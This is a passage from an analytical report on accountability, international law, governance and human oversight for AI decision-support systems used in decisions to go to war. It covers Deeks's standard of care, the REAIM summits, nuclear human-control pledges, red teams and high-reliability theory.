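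The gap is probably smaller than these examples suggest. A leader who starts a war based on an untested forecast has chosen to rely on it and can fairly be blamed for that choice. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, apply similar reasoning to targeting software. They reject strict liability, which would punish people regardless of fault, and propose that judges adapt two existing doctrines, accessory liability and command responsibility. Under command responsibility, superiors can be guilty if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to act. This doctrine is harder to apply to a president deciding on war, who is not supervising someone else's crime, but what the president should have known is just as relevant. A gap remains only where everyone took reasonable care and a war that should not have happened still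 began.

### Logan's answer: evidence without certainty

Logan thinks that the search for accountable AI has concentrated too much on making models transparent. Courts regularly decide who is responsible for events that they did not see, using evidence that is incomplete. Her model is the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which tried people for crimes committed in the wars of the 1990s. Its judges had to assess DNA analysis and satellite images without being experts in either. Logan draws three practices from their work:

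- **Corroboration.** In the trial of Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general, survivors described mass executions near Srebrenica. Shell casings, tissue residues, the contents of graves and aerial photographs supported their accounts. The judges valued the forensic evidence because it agreed with the testimony, and did not treat it as the truth by itself.
- **Contestability.** In the *Popović* case, defence experts attacked the methods and qualifications of the people who had identified victims by DNA. The judges found that the challenge had only strengthened the conclusion that the analysis was reliable.
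- **Authentication.** The United States supplied satellite images showing disturbed earth at mass graves but forbade any discussion in court of how it had made them. In the *Tolimir* case the defence objected that nobody could verify the images. The judges admitted them anyway because they trusted the source.

For a decision on war, corroboration would mean checking a model's assessment against other kinds of evidence. Contestability could mean using a rival system or a team of sceptics to make the case for a different conclusion. Authentication would require a record of where the training data came from and who altered them.

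A big advantage of the approach is that a tribunal or inquiry could judge how people had used a model without waiting for engineers to explain every calculation.

The analogy is weaker for the forecast itself. DNA analysts can measure how often their method is wrong, and the judges in the Krstić case had graves to examine. An inquiry into a forecast of war would have neither check. Corroboration can also fail if the sources secretly share a data feed, as the warning and the newspaper article did in the tanker example.

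The satellite images are a worrying precedent. The judges accepted a government's word about evidence against someone else, but in a dispute over the resort to force, a government might ask an inquiry to trust its classified model as evidence in its own favour. Logan acknowledges that outside parties can limit contestability by withholding information, and a company protecting its trade secrets could do the same.

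A case would also need a body with the authority to hear it. The ICTY could prosecute, try and imprison people, but it had no jurisdiction over the decision to start a war. A national inquiry may cover that decision but usually cannot punish anyone. Rules of evidence can help an overseer reach a conclusion, but they do not give it the power to act on that conclusion.

### Sienknecht's answer: proxy responsibility

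Mitja Sienknecht, one of the researchers who studied integrators, would assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. Sienknecht's *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* proposes that an actor take responsibility for the decisions of another actor, or a machine, that cannot bear it. Parents do something similar when they pay for a window their small child has broken, because they accepted a role that includes answering for the child.

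A state would need an institution to make this work, so Sienknecht proposes an AI oversight body. Her briefs in Erskine's report describe its main features:

- **Members.** It would bring together developers, integrators, decision makers and experts in technology, law and ethics, as well as people from civil society.
- **Place.** It would be part of the military's organisation, alongside its other departments, with strong links to the political, legal and economic systems.
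- **Powers.** It would advise the people deciding on the use of force and give them ethical guidance. Sienknecht also describes it as a mechanism for democratic oversight, but does not give it a veto.

The body would give a leader one place to ask whether to trust a forecast. Its members would know that they might have to answer for the advice, which should make them more careful. In the tanker example, they could have asked for the labelling instructions months before the crisis.

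The body's position and membership might make it less independent. Developers and decision makers would help judge systems they had built or wanted to use, and the military would host the body while also being one of the organisations it examined. People from civil society could provide some balance if they had full access to classified material, but then they could not tell the public what they had seen.

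The body's limited powers raise the question of when its members can fairly be blamed. If they warn against a model and the leader uses it anyway, they should not have to take the blame. If they approve a model and it fails in a way nobody could have foreseen, it is unclear why they would be blameworthy. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they do. A declaration can create a duty to explain, apologise or resign, but it is less obvious that it can make someone guilty of a mistake they could not have prevented.

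The most serious objection is that the body could dilute leaders' responsibility. A president who had started a disastrous war could say that the experts had approved the software. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, insists that the moral burden must stay with the people who decide when and how to use force. Filler also sees a problem with refusing AI that could reasonably have reduced harm to civilians, so a leader could not escape the burden by avoiding the technology.

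Sienknecht could reply that holding one party responsible does not make another less responsible. If a surgeon operates on the wrong knee after a nurse has prepared the wrong leg, both can be fully to blame for their own mistakes. Similarly, the oversight body could answer for whether a model was fit to use, while the leader answered for going to war.

This works in principle, but people in politics often look for someone to share the blame. One safeguard would be to limit the body's written advice to the reliability of the AI system and require the leader to sign a separate statement of the reasons for war. If the war proved to be a mistake, the members would have to explain why they had trusted a bad model, but the leader could not present their signatures as permission to attack.

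## Which laws and international commitments apply?

A leader who has to sign a statement of the reasons for war will need to include a legal one. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against one another, and Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves against an armed attack. A state may also use force with the Security Council's authorisation, or on another state's territory with that state's consent. These Charter rules bind every UN member, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held in 1996 that they apply to any use of force, whatever the weapon.

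### When self-defence is lawful

Roscini (2026) explains in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* that the lawfulness of using force in self-defence depends heavily on timing. A state may use force to stop an attack that has begun, or to prevent the next attack in a series. If a single attack has ended and no more are foreseeable, a forcible response is an unlawful reprisal. An attack that is merely possible does not justify force. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, meaning one that is unavoidable and so close that there is no time for alternatives to force, but others dispute this.

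The response must also be necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary only if the state has no reasonable alternative, such as negotiation or sanctions. The state does not have to try these first if it can reasonably expect them to fail.

Lawyers disagree about how to judge proportionality. Some compare the response with the attack, but most compare it with what the state needs to do to stop the attack. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, for example, Britain generally left military targets on the Argentine mainland alone. The scale of the response still counts as evidence. After a mine of unknown origin damaged an American warship without killing anyone, the United States destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft. The ICJ found in 2003 that this response was disproportionate.

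### How an AI warning fits these tests

Suppose the imagined warning-and-options system shows a leader an 85% chance that the neighbouring state will attack within a week. The attack has not begun, so a leader who struck first could rely only on the disputed right to use force against an imminent attack. A week also leaves time to telephone the neighbour, go to the Security Council or reinforce the border, so force would be hard to defend as necessary, and an earlier warning would make it harder still.

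The leader also needs to know what kind of attack to expect in order to judge what response would be proportionate. A forecast that does not distinguish a raid on a border post from a full invasion would be little help, even if it gave an accurate probability of an attack.

Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard, whose work Roscini discusses, instead suggest that if AI predicts the future better than people do, the law should allow states to act earlier. A state might then prevent a war by removing a foreign ruler who was certain to attack eventually. Roscini objects that they mistake probability for certainty, and that even if a distant attack were certain, there would be time to try peaceful means. The first objection holds even for very good forecasts. If states started 20 wars based on perfectly calibrated 90% forecasts, about two would be against countries that were not going to attack.

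AI could still help a government obey the law. Roscini suggests using it to compare alternatives to force, or to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill and how much it would damage the environment. Software might also estimate whether an attacker will strike again, much as some American courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. But armed attacks are much rarer than criminal cases, so there would be far less data to base an estimate on.

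Roscini's main doubt is whether programmers can translate ideas such as "reasonable" and "excessive" into code. This is a stronger objection to older software than to current language models, which can generate arguments for either side of whether a response is excessive. Checking whether those arguments are right is harder, because there are few decided cases to test them against.

Using AI could raise the legal standard. A state has to judge necessity and proportionality from all the information reasonably available to it, and AI makes more information available. A government whose own software had predicted that sanctions would work might struggle to explain why it went to war instead. Showing a court a 90% forecast of attack would not be enough either. In Roscini's view, the system would at least have to indicate the grounds for its conclusion.

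### Deeks's standard of care

The Charter has no rule for a state that sincerely but wrongly believes it is under attack. Ashley Deeks, who devised the scenarios about armed underwater vehicles, tentatively concludes that the law can excuse such an error only if the state acted in good faith and was objectively reasonable. Good faith means the state honestly believed it had to defend itself. Objective reasonableness means a careful state with the same information could have believed so too. Information the state learned later does not count against it.

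Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", which could be read more strictly, making every mistaken response unlawful. States have given little guidance. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible if it had mistakenly believed it was under attack. Several other governments, including those of Britain, France and Japan, seemed to agree. But in its 2003 judgment the ICJ called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective", so a court might be less forgiving than those governments.

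For a state that uses AI, Deeks's standard would demand work at several stages:

- **While building the system**, the state would need enough good data, protection against tampering, and realistic tests that allow for meetings with other states' autonomous systems. It would also have to make sure that the system used force only when necessary and in proportion to the attack.
- **Before deployment**, it should require very high confidence in the system's performance, ask friendly hackers to attack it, and test it against a rival system run by its own staff or an ally.
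- **After a mistake**, it would have to prove that it had been reasonable. It should switch the system off, test it again and quickly contact the country it had attacked, perhaps sharing technical evidence. It might owe compensation even if the law excused the error.

Governments might agree that any reasonable state would make the checks before deployment. If they do not agree, Deeks suggests they consider a higher standard, "abundance of caution", which would require those checks.

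The standard would apply to decision-support systems as well as automated ones. In the milk tanker example, a ministry would have trouble showing it had been reasonable if it had never asked how the company labelled its images, but would have a much better case if it had asked and received a false answer. In either case, it would struggle to demonstrate "very high confidence", because the software is so rarely tested in real crises.

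What counts as reasonable also changes over time. International law can excuse a state for an unforeseen event beyond its control, but not if the state accepted the risk of that event. Deeks thinks an accidental fight between two countries' unmanned vehicles might have qualified for this excuse in 2015, when such vehicles were rare, but now both countries should foresee it.

Deeks calls these conclusions preliminary because lawyers have written little on the subject. The conclusions interpret binding law, but it is not yet clear whether states or courts will accept them.

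### Do the rules on military AI leave out the decision to go to war?

Erskine and Miller believe that international regulation has a "blind spot". Diplomats have concentrated on AI used in battle, especially weapons, and have rarely discussed limits on AI that informs the decision to fight. Erskine and Miller say this is because decision-support software does not look like a weapon and often has civilian uses, and because governments discuss war in secret and dislike outside limits on how they decide. The main agreements partly support this view.

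One international commitment that applies is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and 51 states had endorsed by the end of that November. Erskine and Miller describe it as treating military AI in terms of weapons and the law on conduct in war. This is too narrow, according to a commentary by two Pentagon officials, one of whom helped to develop the declaration (Steene and Jenks, 2023). They explain that "military AI capabilities" also include intelligence analysis and decision support for defence leaders at all levels. The declaration emphasises humanitarian law but also mentions international law in general.

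Some of the declaration's ten measures would be useful in a decision on war, such as having senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems and giving users training that reduces automation bias. Another measure, that each system should have explicit and well-defined uses, is hard to reconcile with giving staff a general-purpose chatbot. Under the declaration, states should ensure that their "military organizations" adopt the measures, so they might not cover a civilian intelligence agency or a president's own office.

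Governments went further at the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in Seoul in September 2024. The summit's Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) lists miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks of military AI, and names the UN Charter among the laws that may apply. But its list of uses that deserve special attention includes decision support only "for combat operations". South Korea's Foreign Ministry counted 61 states in support. China did not sign, as AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported.

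The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Its outcome document, REAIM's Pathways to Action, states that decision-support systems should support human judgement and not replace it, and does not limit this principle to combat. It also recommends audit trails, attention to emergent behaviour, and arrangements for communicating in a crisis. However, it does not mention the UN Charter or nuclear weapons, and the legal reviews it recommends are for weapons and methods of warfare.

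Fewer governments supported this document than the previous one. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it at the summit, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The list of signatories in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45, but still does not include the United States or China.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, by 159 votes to two, with five abstentions. The resolution affirms that the UN Charter applies to military AI at every stage from design to use, and warns that AI could lower the threshold for conflict. Russia and North Korea had cast the only votes against the draft in committee, according to the United Nations.

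The resolution also asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. In the UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), several states warned that faster operations or technical failures could cause misunderstandings and make the use of force more likely. Others thought better information could calm a crisis. The report's summary of these views creates no obligations.

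A further resolution led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, the first of its kind under UN auspices (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). The meeting was an informal exchange, and the UN's disarmament office was to write a factual summary afterwards. According to *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Geneva research centre GCSP, such meetings could become a permanent forum, but the great powers' reluctance will probably make this difficult.

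Erskine and Miller are therefore right that hardly any rules deal specifically with AI advice about going to war. They acknowledge that governments have begun to discuss the risk, but those governments have agreed on little beyond general principles.

The gap is smaller for automated self-defence, because rules on autonomous weapons can cover it. The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, quoted by Roscini, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An armed underwater vehicle that returns fire by itself fits this definition. With some exceptions, senior officials must review such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The directive also requires that relevant staff be able to understand and audit the technology. Software that only advises a president is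 not a weapon, so these reviews would not apply to it.

An international agreement on autonomous weapons would have the same limit. At UN talks in November 2026, governments committed to developing regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Opposition from arms producers including the United States and Russia weakened the commitment, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) adds that it left open whether the regulations would be legally binding.

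### Pledges to keep people in control

Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the gap, because several governments have made promises about the decision to use them. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States pledged to keep a human in the loop. That year it also joined Britain and France in promising to "maintain human control", in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

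The American pledge covers all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision, and the Seoul Blueprint uses almost the same phrase. An AI-assisted warning of a missile attack would presumably be part of informing the president. But a government could claim to have kept its promise if an officer read the warning and passed it on, even with no means of checking it.

Governments can also drop such language. When the United States launched the Political Declaration in February 2023, the State Department emphasised that people would keep the power to decide on nuclear weapons, according to the Potomac Officers Club. The ten measures in the November version do not mention nuclear weapons.

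A broader pledge may have followed in November 2026, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This would include a decision to start a conventional war. But Voice of America reported that month that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. According to Catherine Thorbecke in December 2026, China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Without an agreed text, it is unclear whether "involved" means approving each attack or only approving an automated system's rules in advance.

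On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a written agreement on AI among more countries, called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposal is about AI in general, so its effect on decisions about war would depend on whether governments agreed to include their military and intelligence agencies.

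### What binds a state, and who could check?

These commitments differ in legal force and in how easily other countries could find out whether a state was complying:

| Commitment | Legal force | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | Binding treaty | Courts, the Security Council and other states can examine a use of force afterwards |
| Political Declaration | None | States promise to publish "appropriate information" |
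| Seoul Blueprint | None | No inspections |
| A Coruña Pathways | None | States may share information voluntarily |
| Resolution 79/239 | A recommendation, though the Charter it cites is binding | No inspections |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding inside the US Defense Department, which can change it | Internal reviews |
| Nuclear pledges | Political promises | No agreed method |
| Trump–Xi agreement | Political promise with no published text | No agreed wording to check against |
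| Manchester Compact | None yet | Independent checks are part of the proposal |

Even the Charter is hard to enforce. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto action against itself or an ally. Still, a use of force is usually visible, so other governments can at least demand a justification.

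A promise about how a leader will decide is harder to check than a limit on missile silos, which inspectors can count. Satellite photographs cannot show whether a person or an AI model wrote the assessment on a president's desk. Inspectors would need access to the briefing, the software and the people who used them, which no government is likely to offer a rival. A state could also change its software the day after passing an inspection.

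The Political Declaration asks states to release some information about how they carry out its measures, but it leaves the technical checking to each state. It calls for data sources and design methods that the state's own defence personnel can audit, and Steene and Jenks note that it does not give outsiders the same access. These audits could help a ministry find its own mistakes, but a neighbouring state would still have to rely on the ministry's account of them.

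Deeks's standard would give states a reason to reveal more, at least after an accident. A government that wanted another country to excuse a mistaken attack would have to show how it had tested the system and what output the system had produced. It could do so quickly only if it had kept records of both in a form it was willing to release.

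## How can the added complexity be managed?

A government can release test results and records after a mistaken attack only if someone was assigned to produce them beforehand. Companies call the rules that assign such jobs "AI governance". Governance can specify who checks each part of an organisation of people and models, who must be told when a part changes, and who has the authority to stop using it, although the organisation will still be complex.

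### Osoba's minimal standard

Osoba, who has worked at LinkedIn and RAND, proposes a minimal governance standard that adapts private-sector practice to defence. Osoba considers this urgent because militaries have no clear precedent for governing the complexity that AI adds. A standard also matters for international stability. Erskine and Miller quote Osoba's view that such stability requires responsible states to subject their security operations, including the decision to go to war, to international norms and ethical mandates. A government will struggle to do this if nobody in it knows which models contributed to a decision.

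A well-known example of private-sector governance is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. It divides the work into four functions. This is not Osoba's own list, but it shows how short a standard for the imagined warning-and-options system could be:

- **Govern.** The ministry names one official to answer for each set of models, and another for the threat analysis, where their outputs come together.
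- **Map.** These officials write down what each model is for and where its data came from. The planning models exist to suggest uses of force, so the leader needs to know that the lack of a peaceful option on their list means nothing.
- **Measure.** Staff count the warning models' false alarms, check how many of the outlier models' finds were genuine, and ask commanders whether the planning models' suggestions are feasible.
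- **Manage.** The ministry decides in advance what error rate would make it withdraw a model, and who would then tell the leader.

The second function might have helped the official catch the mistake about the milk tankers, but only if the official had asked what the labels meant. An official who wrote only "satellite images of vehicles" would have missed the mistake while still complying with the standard.

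In a brief for Erskine's report, Osoba argues that even a programme specified in little detail could foster a culture of accountability. Such a culture would combine technical know-how with the judgement people need because the main concepts of governance are contested. For example, two officials may agree that a forecast must be explainable but disagree about whether a list of its inputs counts as an explanation. A longer rule book would probably add more terms for them to dispute. They may get better at settling such questions if they have to do so regularly and defend their answers.

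Many organisations have principles but lack the procedures to go with them. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 sets out principles but no operational standard yet.

### Can a short standard change how people behave?

No defence ministry has tested Osoba's proposal on decisions about war, but hospitals have tried something similar. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported on a 19-item surgical safety checklist, which staff use to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. In eight hospitals around the world, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after they introduced the checklist. When the Canadian province of Ontario later had its hospitals adopt surgical checklists, a study of 101 of them found that the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance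 could explain. Nearly all of these hospitals had reported using the checklist.

The first study had no comparison group, so other improvements may explain some of its result. But together the two results suggest that a short standard works when people use it to talk to each other and does little when they only tick the boxes. Küsters and Conradie found the same box-ticking in military targeting, where human oversight is often mainly a formality.

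Better evidence supports the link between accountability and care. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues had people do simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. This supports Osoba's expectation, but mainly for work whose quality a ministry can check, such as forecasts of troop movements.

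### Experts, training and a standing challenge

Jenny Davis, who proposed experts-in-the-loop, would make senior officers and intelligence specialists core decision makers. In her brief for Erskine's report, she also recommends that states prohibit the automation of decisions to use force, and that they keep training and assessing these experts in their own fields as well as in AI. The assessment matters because experts who rely on a model for years may become deskilled, keeping their title and rank but losing some of the knowledge that qualified them.

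Perry World House warns that simply putting a human in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. Expertise helps but does not remove the problem. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and found that simple statistical rules often did better. A regional expert is therefore more useful for spotting errors in a model's interpretation, such as what the lorries were carrying, than for producing a rival estimate of the probability of war.

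Training can improve forecasts somewhat. American intelligence agencies sponsored a tournament in which people forecast real political events. Those who received less than an hour of training in probability and common biases had accuracy scores 6% to 11% better than those who received none, and the advantage appeared in each of four years.

Training people to resist automation bias has had more mixed results. In another experiment by Skitka and colleagues, training made participants less likely to follow a wrong instruction from a computer, but no more likely to notice a problem that the computer had failed to report. Two people working together made each kind of mistake as often as one person alone. A trained officer might therefore question a false warning of an attack but still miss a real attack that the software had failed to detect, and adding a second officer might not prevent either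 mistake.

Yee-Kuang Heng, a professor at the University of Tokyo, thinks governments have put too much effort into training models and too little into training the people who use them. In his brief for Erskine's report, he recommends teaching analysts "futures literacy", the ability to think through several possible futures, as part of their AI training. He also wants a standing "challenge function", a group that questions assessments people and AI have produced together. It should start work well before a crisis, so that analysts are used to having their conclusions questioned.

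Britain has built institutions of this type. After the Chilcot inquiry criticised the government's groupthink over Iraq, the Ministry of Defence published a handbook in 2018 that encouraged staff at every level to raise reasonable challenges. In 2022 it set up an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge, which uses wargames and outside experts to test assumptions. Both measures could also help officials question AI-assisted assessments, but there is no public evidence that either has changed a decision on war.

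A challenge can also make an assessment worse. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, produce a competing analysis of Soviet military power. Team B predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had 235. The group also found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, and took this as a sign that one might exist in secret. Its members had been chosen for their pessimistic view of the Soviet Union, so they replaced the CIA's assumptions with their own.

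Assigning someone to challenge a model's forecast may have little effect. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a genuine dissenter stimulated more original thinking in a group than someone told to argue the other side. A ministry might do better to find an analyst who already doubts the forecast and protect that person's career.

The group also needs to be close enough to the leader in the organisation for its work to be read, but not so close that it risks adopting the leader's views. Leaders can also close the group. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment had questioned official estimates since the 1970s, but in March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its closure and asked for a plan to rebuild it in line with his department's priorities.

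Another option is to use AI as the challenger. The American intelligence community's research agency has a programme called REASON to develop software that comments on analysts' draft reports, suggests evidence they have overlooked and points out weak arguments. Such software could be cheap enough to use on every report, but it would offer little protection against a mistake in data that both it and the analyst's model relied on.

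### Safety reviews and red teams

Assaad and Williams recommend that trained experts carry out a formal safety review before a ministry adopts a decision-support system. The experts may conclude that the ministry should not use the system at all. If they approve it, they should list the necessary precautions and the events that would trigger a reassessment. The review should cover security, trust and legal liability as well as technical faults, and the ministry should document what the software does and what the people around it are responsible for.

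Assaad and Williams do not give a list of triggers, but several would suit the imagined system:

| Trigger | What reviewers should ask |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces a model | Does the new version make different mistakes? |
| The ministry adds a data feed | Do other parts of the system already use the same source? |
| Staff use a model for a new purpose | Did anyone test it for this? |
| A period of peace gives way to a crisis | Are the training data still relevant? |

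The last trigger requires a new review just when reviewers have the least time. The ministry could avoid this by reviewing the system for crisis conditions in advance and deciding which functions to switch off in a crisis. For example, it might keep the warning models running but stop using the planning models' predictions of enemy movements, which depend on peacetime data.

Reviewers also need to consider how changing or removing a tool affects its users. Karina Vold recommends continual monitoring in her brief for Erskine's report, because a tool can become so much a part of how people think that losing it impairs their own abilities. Reviewers could have staff work without the software for a day to see how much they still know how to do.

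A ministry that reviews its own software may be reluctant to reject something it has already paid for. Assaad and Williams suggest an independent regulator to check that reviews are done properly, inspired by the control of other hazardous technologies such as nuclear power. But nuclear regulators can inspect a physical plant and compare its operation with decades of experience elsewhere, while an AI regulator would have to assess classified software that changes every few months, with no comparable record.

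In a red-team exercise, people play an adversary and try to make the organisation fail. In his brief for Erskine's report, Osoba recommends regular exercises to look for blind spots and vulnerabilities that AI has introduced. The exercise should include the whole organisation, not only the software. In the imagined system, a red team might plant a false story in a newspaper, alter one stream of traffic counts, and see whether any human adviser notices before the threat analysis reaches the person playing the leader.

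Such exercises are better at revealing weaknesses than at proving that none exist. If a red team makes 20 independent attempts and all fail, their true success rate could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate the chance of 20 failures in a row is 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. A real adversary may also think of an attack that the red team did not.

An organisation can also refuse to learn from an exercise. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a very large American wargame, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the opposing side. He used motorcycle messengers to avoid electronic surveillance and launched a surprise attack that sank 16 American warships in the simulation. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what his forces could do, and the American side then won. The organisers had practical reasons to restart, since thousands of troops were waiting to continue, but Van Riper resigned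 in protest at the restrictions.

### Slack, incident reports and responsible officers

Neil Renic argues for slack partly because it makes an organisation more resilient. In his brief for Erskine's report, he compares a heavily optimised decision process with the supply chains that failed during the COVID-19 pandemic. They held few spare goods to keep costs low, so they could not cope when conditions changed. An organisation deciding whether to go to war similarly needs spare time and people to handle situations that its software does not fit.

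Slack looks like the opposite of efficiency, but an organisation without any can become slower. Suppose one reviewer checks AI assessments, which arrive at random and take an hour each on average, with some much quicker than others. In a standard mathematical model of a queue, the average wait before a check begins is

ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) hours

where ρ is the share of time that the reviewer is busy. A reviewer who is busy half the time keeps an assessment waiting for an hour on average. At 90% the wait is nine hours, and at 95% it is 19 hours. A ministry that cuts its reviewing staff until everyone is always busy may save money in a quiet year and then face long delays when a crisis produces more assessments.

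Incident reporting lets organisations learn from mistakes before they cause disasters. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. In 1976, NASA began a confidential reporting system for all of American aviation, which gives people who report their own unintentional mistakes some protection from penalties.

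One intelligence agency may discover a fault in a model that several others use, so agencies would need a way to share incident reports. A useful report would cover near misses, such as a forecast that an analyst rejected after noticing that the labels were wrong. It would have to reach people with different security clearances without revealing secret sources. Aviation can collect reports from millions of flights a year, but serious forecasts of war are rare, so ministries would need to report problems with everyday assessments too.

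Reports are useful only if they reach someone who can act on them. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian major general, writes in his brief for Erskine's report that militaries often keep lessons in a separate system that has difficulty influencing strategic decisions. He proposes making collecting and applying lessons part of normal work.

*AI for Military Decision Making* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, focuses on the operational level of war, where commanders must combine a lot of information quickly. It recommends that commanders who use AI decision support take precautions such as appointing a responsible-AI officer, who could keep the record of incidents, check that users have the right training and tell the commander when a system is unsuitable. This officer would work inside one organisation every day, unlike the members of the AI oversight body that Sienknecht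 proposes.

Britain already has officers of this kind. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024, requires the ministry's main organisations to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, who oversee how their organisations apply the ministry's ethical principles for AI. This shows that a large ministry can give the job to a named person, but no public evaluation has established that the ministry's AI systems have become safer or its assessments more accurate. The officers' influence will depend on whether they can delay a project that a more senior officer wants.

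### Can organisations manage this much complexity?

Charles Perrow expected serious accidents in any system that was both complex and tightly coupled. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, began to study hazardous organisations that seemed to have surprisingly few accidents. They looked at American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a company that ran a nuclear power station. Their explanation became known as high-reliability theory.

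According to this theory, such organisations succeed because their leaders put safety first, their staff train constantly, and several people or devices can perform each vital task. They also shift authority to whoever has the relevant knowledge. On an aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor who sees something wrong on the flight deck can stop a landing. In a ministry that worked this way, an analyst who found a fault in the traffic data could halt the threat analysis without a general's permission.

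The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of how the American military handled nuclear weapons. He had expected the evidence to favour high-reliability theory, because there had been no accidental nuclear war. Instead he found a long series of near-accidents, some of which the safeguards themselves had caused.

On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators at Moorestown in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. The Air Force had hurriedly turned the radar towards Cuba to fill a gap in its warning system. A test tape simulating an attack was running when a satellite appeared over the horizon, and the operators confused the simulation with a real object. Officers learned that the warning was false when no explosion followed.

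A backup could have caused a more serious false alarm in 1968. The Air Force kept a B-52 bomber in the air near Thule in Greenland so its crew could check on the missile-warning radar there if headquarters lost contact with it. In January that year, one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar station, headquarters would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, just as it would in a Soviet attack.

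Sagan later described three ways redundancy (the use of backups) can make a system less safe. A backup can introduce a fault that disables everything else. People may take less care because they know someone else is also checking. And an organisation that feels safer may take bigger risks, such as running its system faster.

To illustrate the second danger, suppose one careful reviewer misses 10% of serious errors in AI assessments. Three equally careful reviewers working independently would together miss only 0.1% (0.1³). But if each relied on the other two and so missed half of the errors, they would together miss 12.5% (0.5³), more than one careful reviewer would. Adding experts, a challenge group and a second AI model to the imagined system could therefore weaken it if each assumed that the others had done the checking.

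Sagan also found that the military was slow to learn from near-accidents, partly because the people involved had reason to hide or play down their mistakes. This supports using confidential incident reports, but also suggests that a ministry may find them hard to introduce.

High-reliability researchers can reply that other safeguards stopped each of these errors before it led to war. Sagan gives more of the credit to luck. Nobody can tell from the record how much each contributed, because the Cold War happened only once.

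The theories may apply to different parts of a decision on war. A carrier's crew can land aircraft many times a day, see immediately whether each landing was safe, and improve. The warning models and the analysts who check them could have a similar routine, with frequent reports and quick feedback. The leader who decides whether to attack gets no such practice. Even very reliable analysts would not make that decision reliable, though they could mean fewer false warnings lead to it.

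### Could slower decisions weaken deterrence?

Every check takes time, and Osoba's brief for Erskine's report describes a hypothetical scenario in which the delay makes war more likely. In it, an inefficient governance process slows a state's decisions, which changes its adversary's calculations and weakens deterrence.

Suppose a neighbour could seize an island in 48 hours. The defending government needs 24 hours to decide and another 12 to move its forces, so the forces would arrive after 36 hours, in time to resist. If a new approval process for AI-assisted intelligence added 20 hours, the forces would arrive after 56 hours and have to retake the island, which is harder. The neighbour might doubt that the government would try.

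In the simple deterrence model described earlier, the adversary held back because (p − q) × L was 89, well above its gain of 20. If the delay cuts p, the adversary's estimate of the chance of a military response, from 90% to 20%, the result falls to 19 and the attack looks worthwhile. This can happen even if the defending government is just as willing to fight as before, as long as the adversary expects it to act too late.

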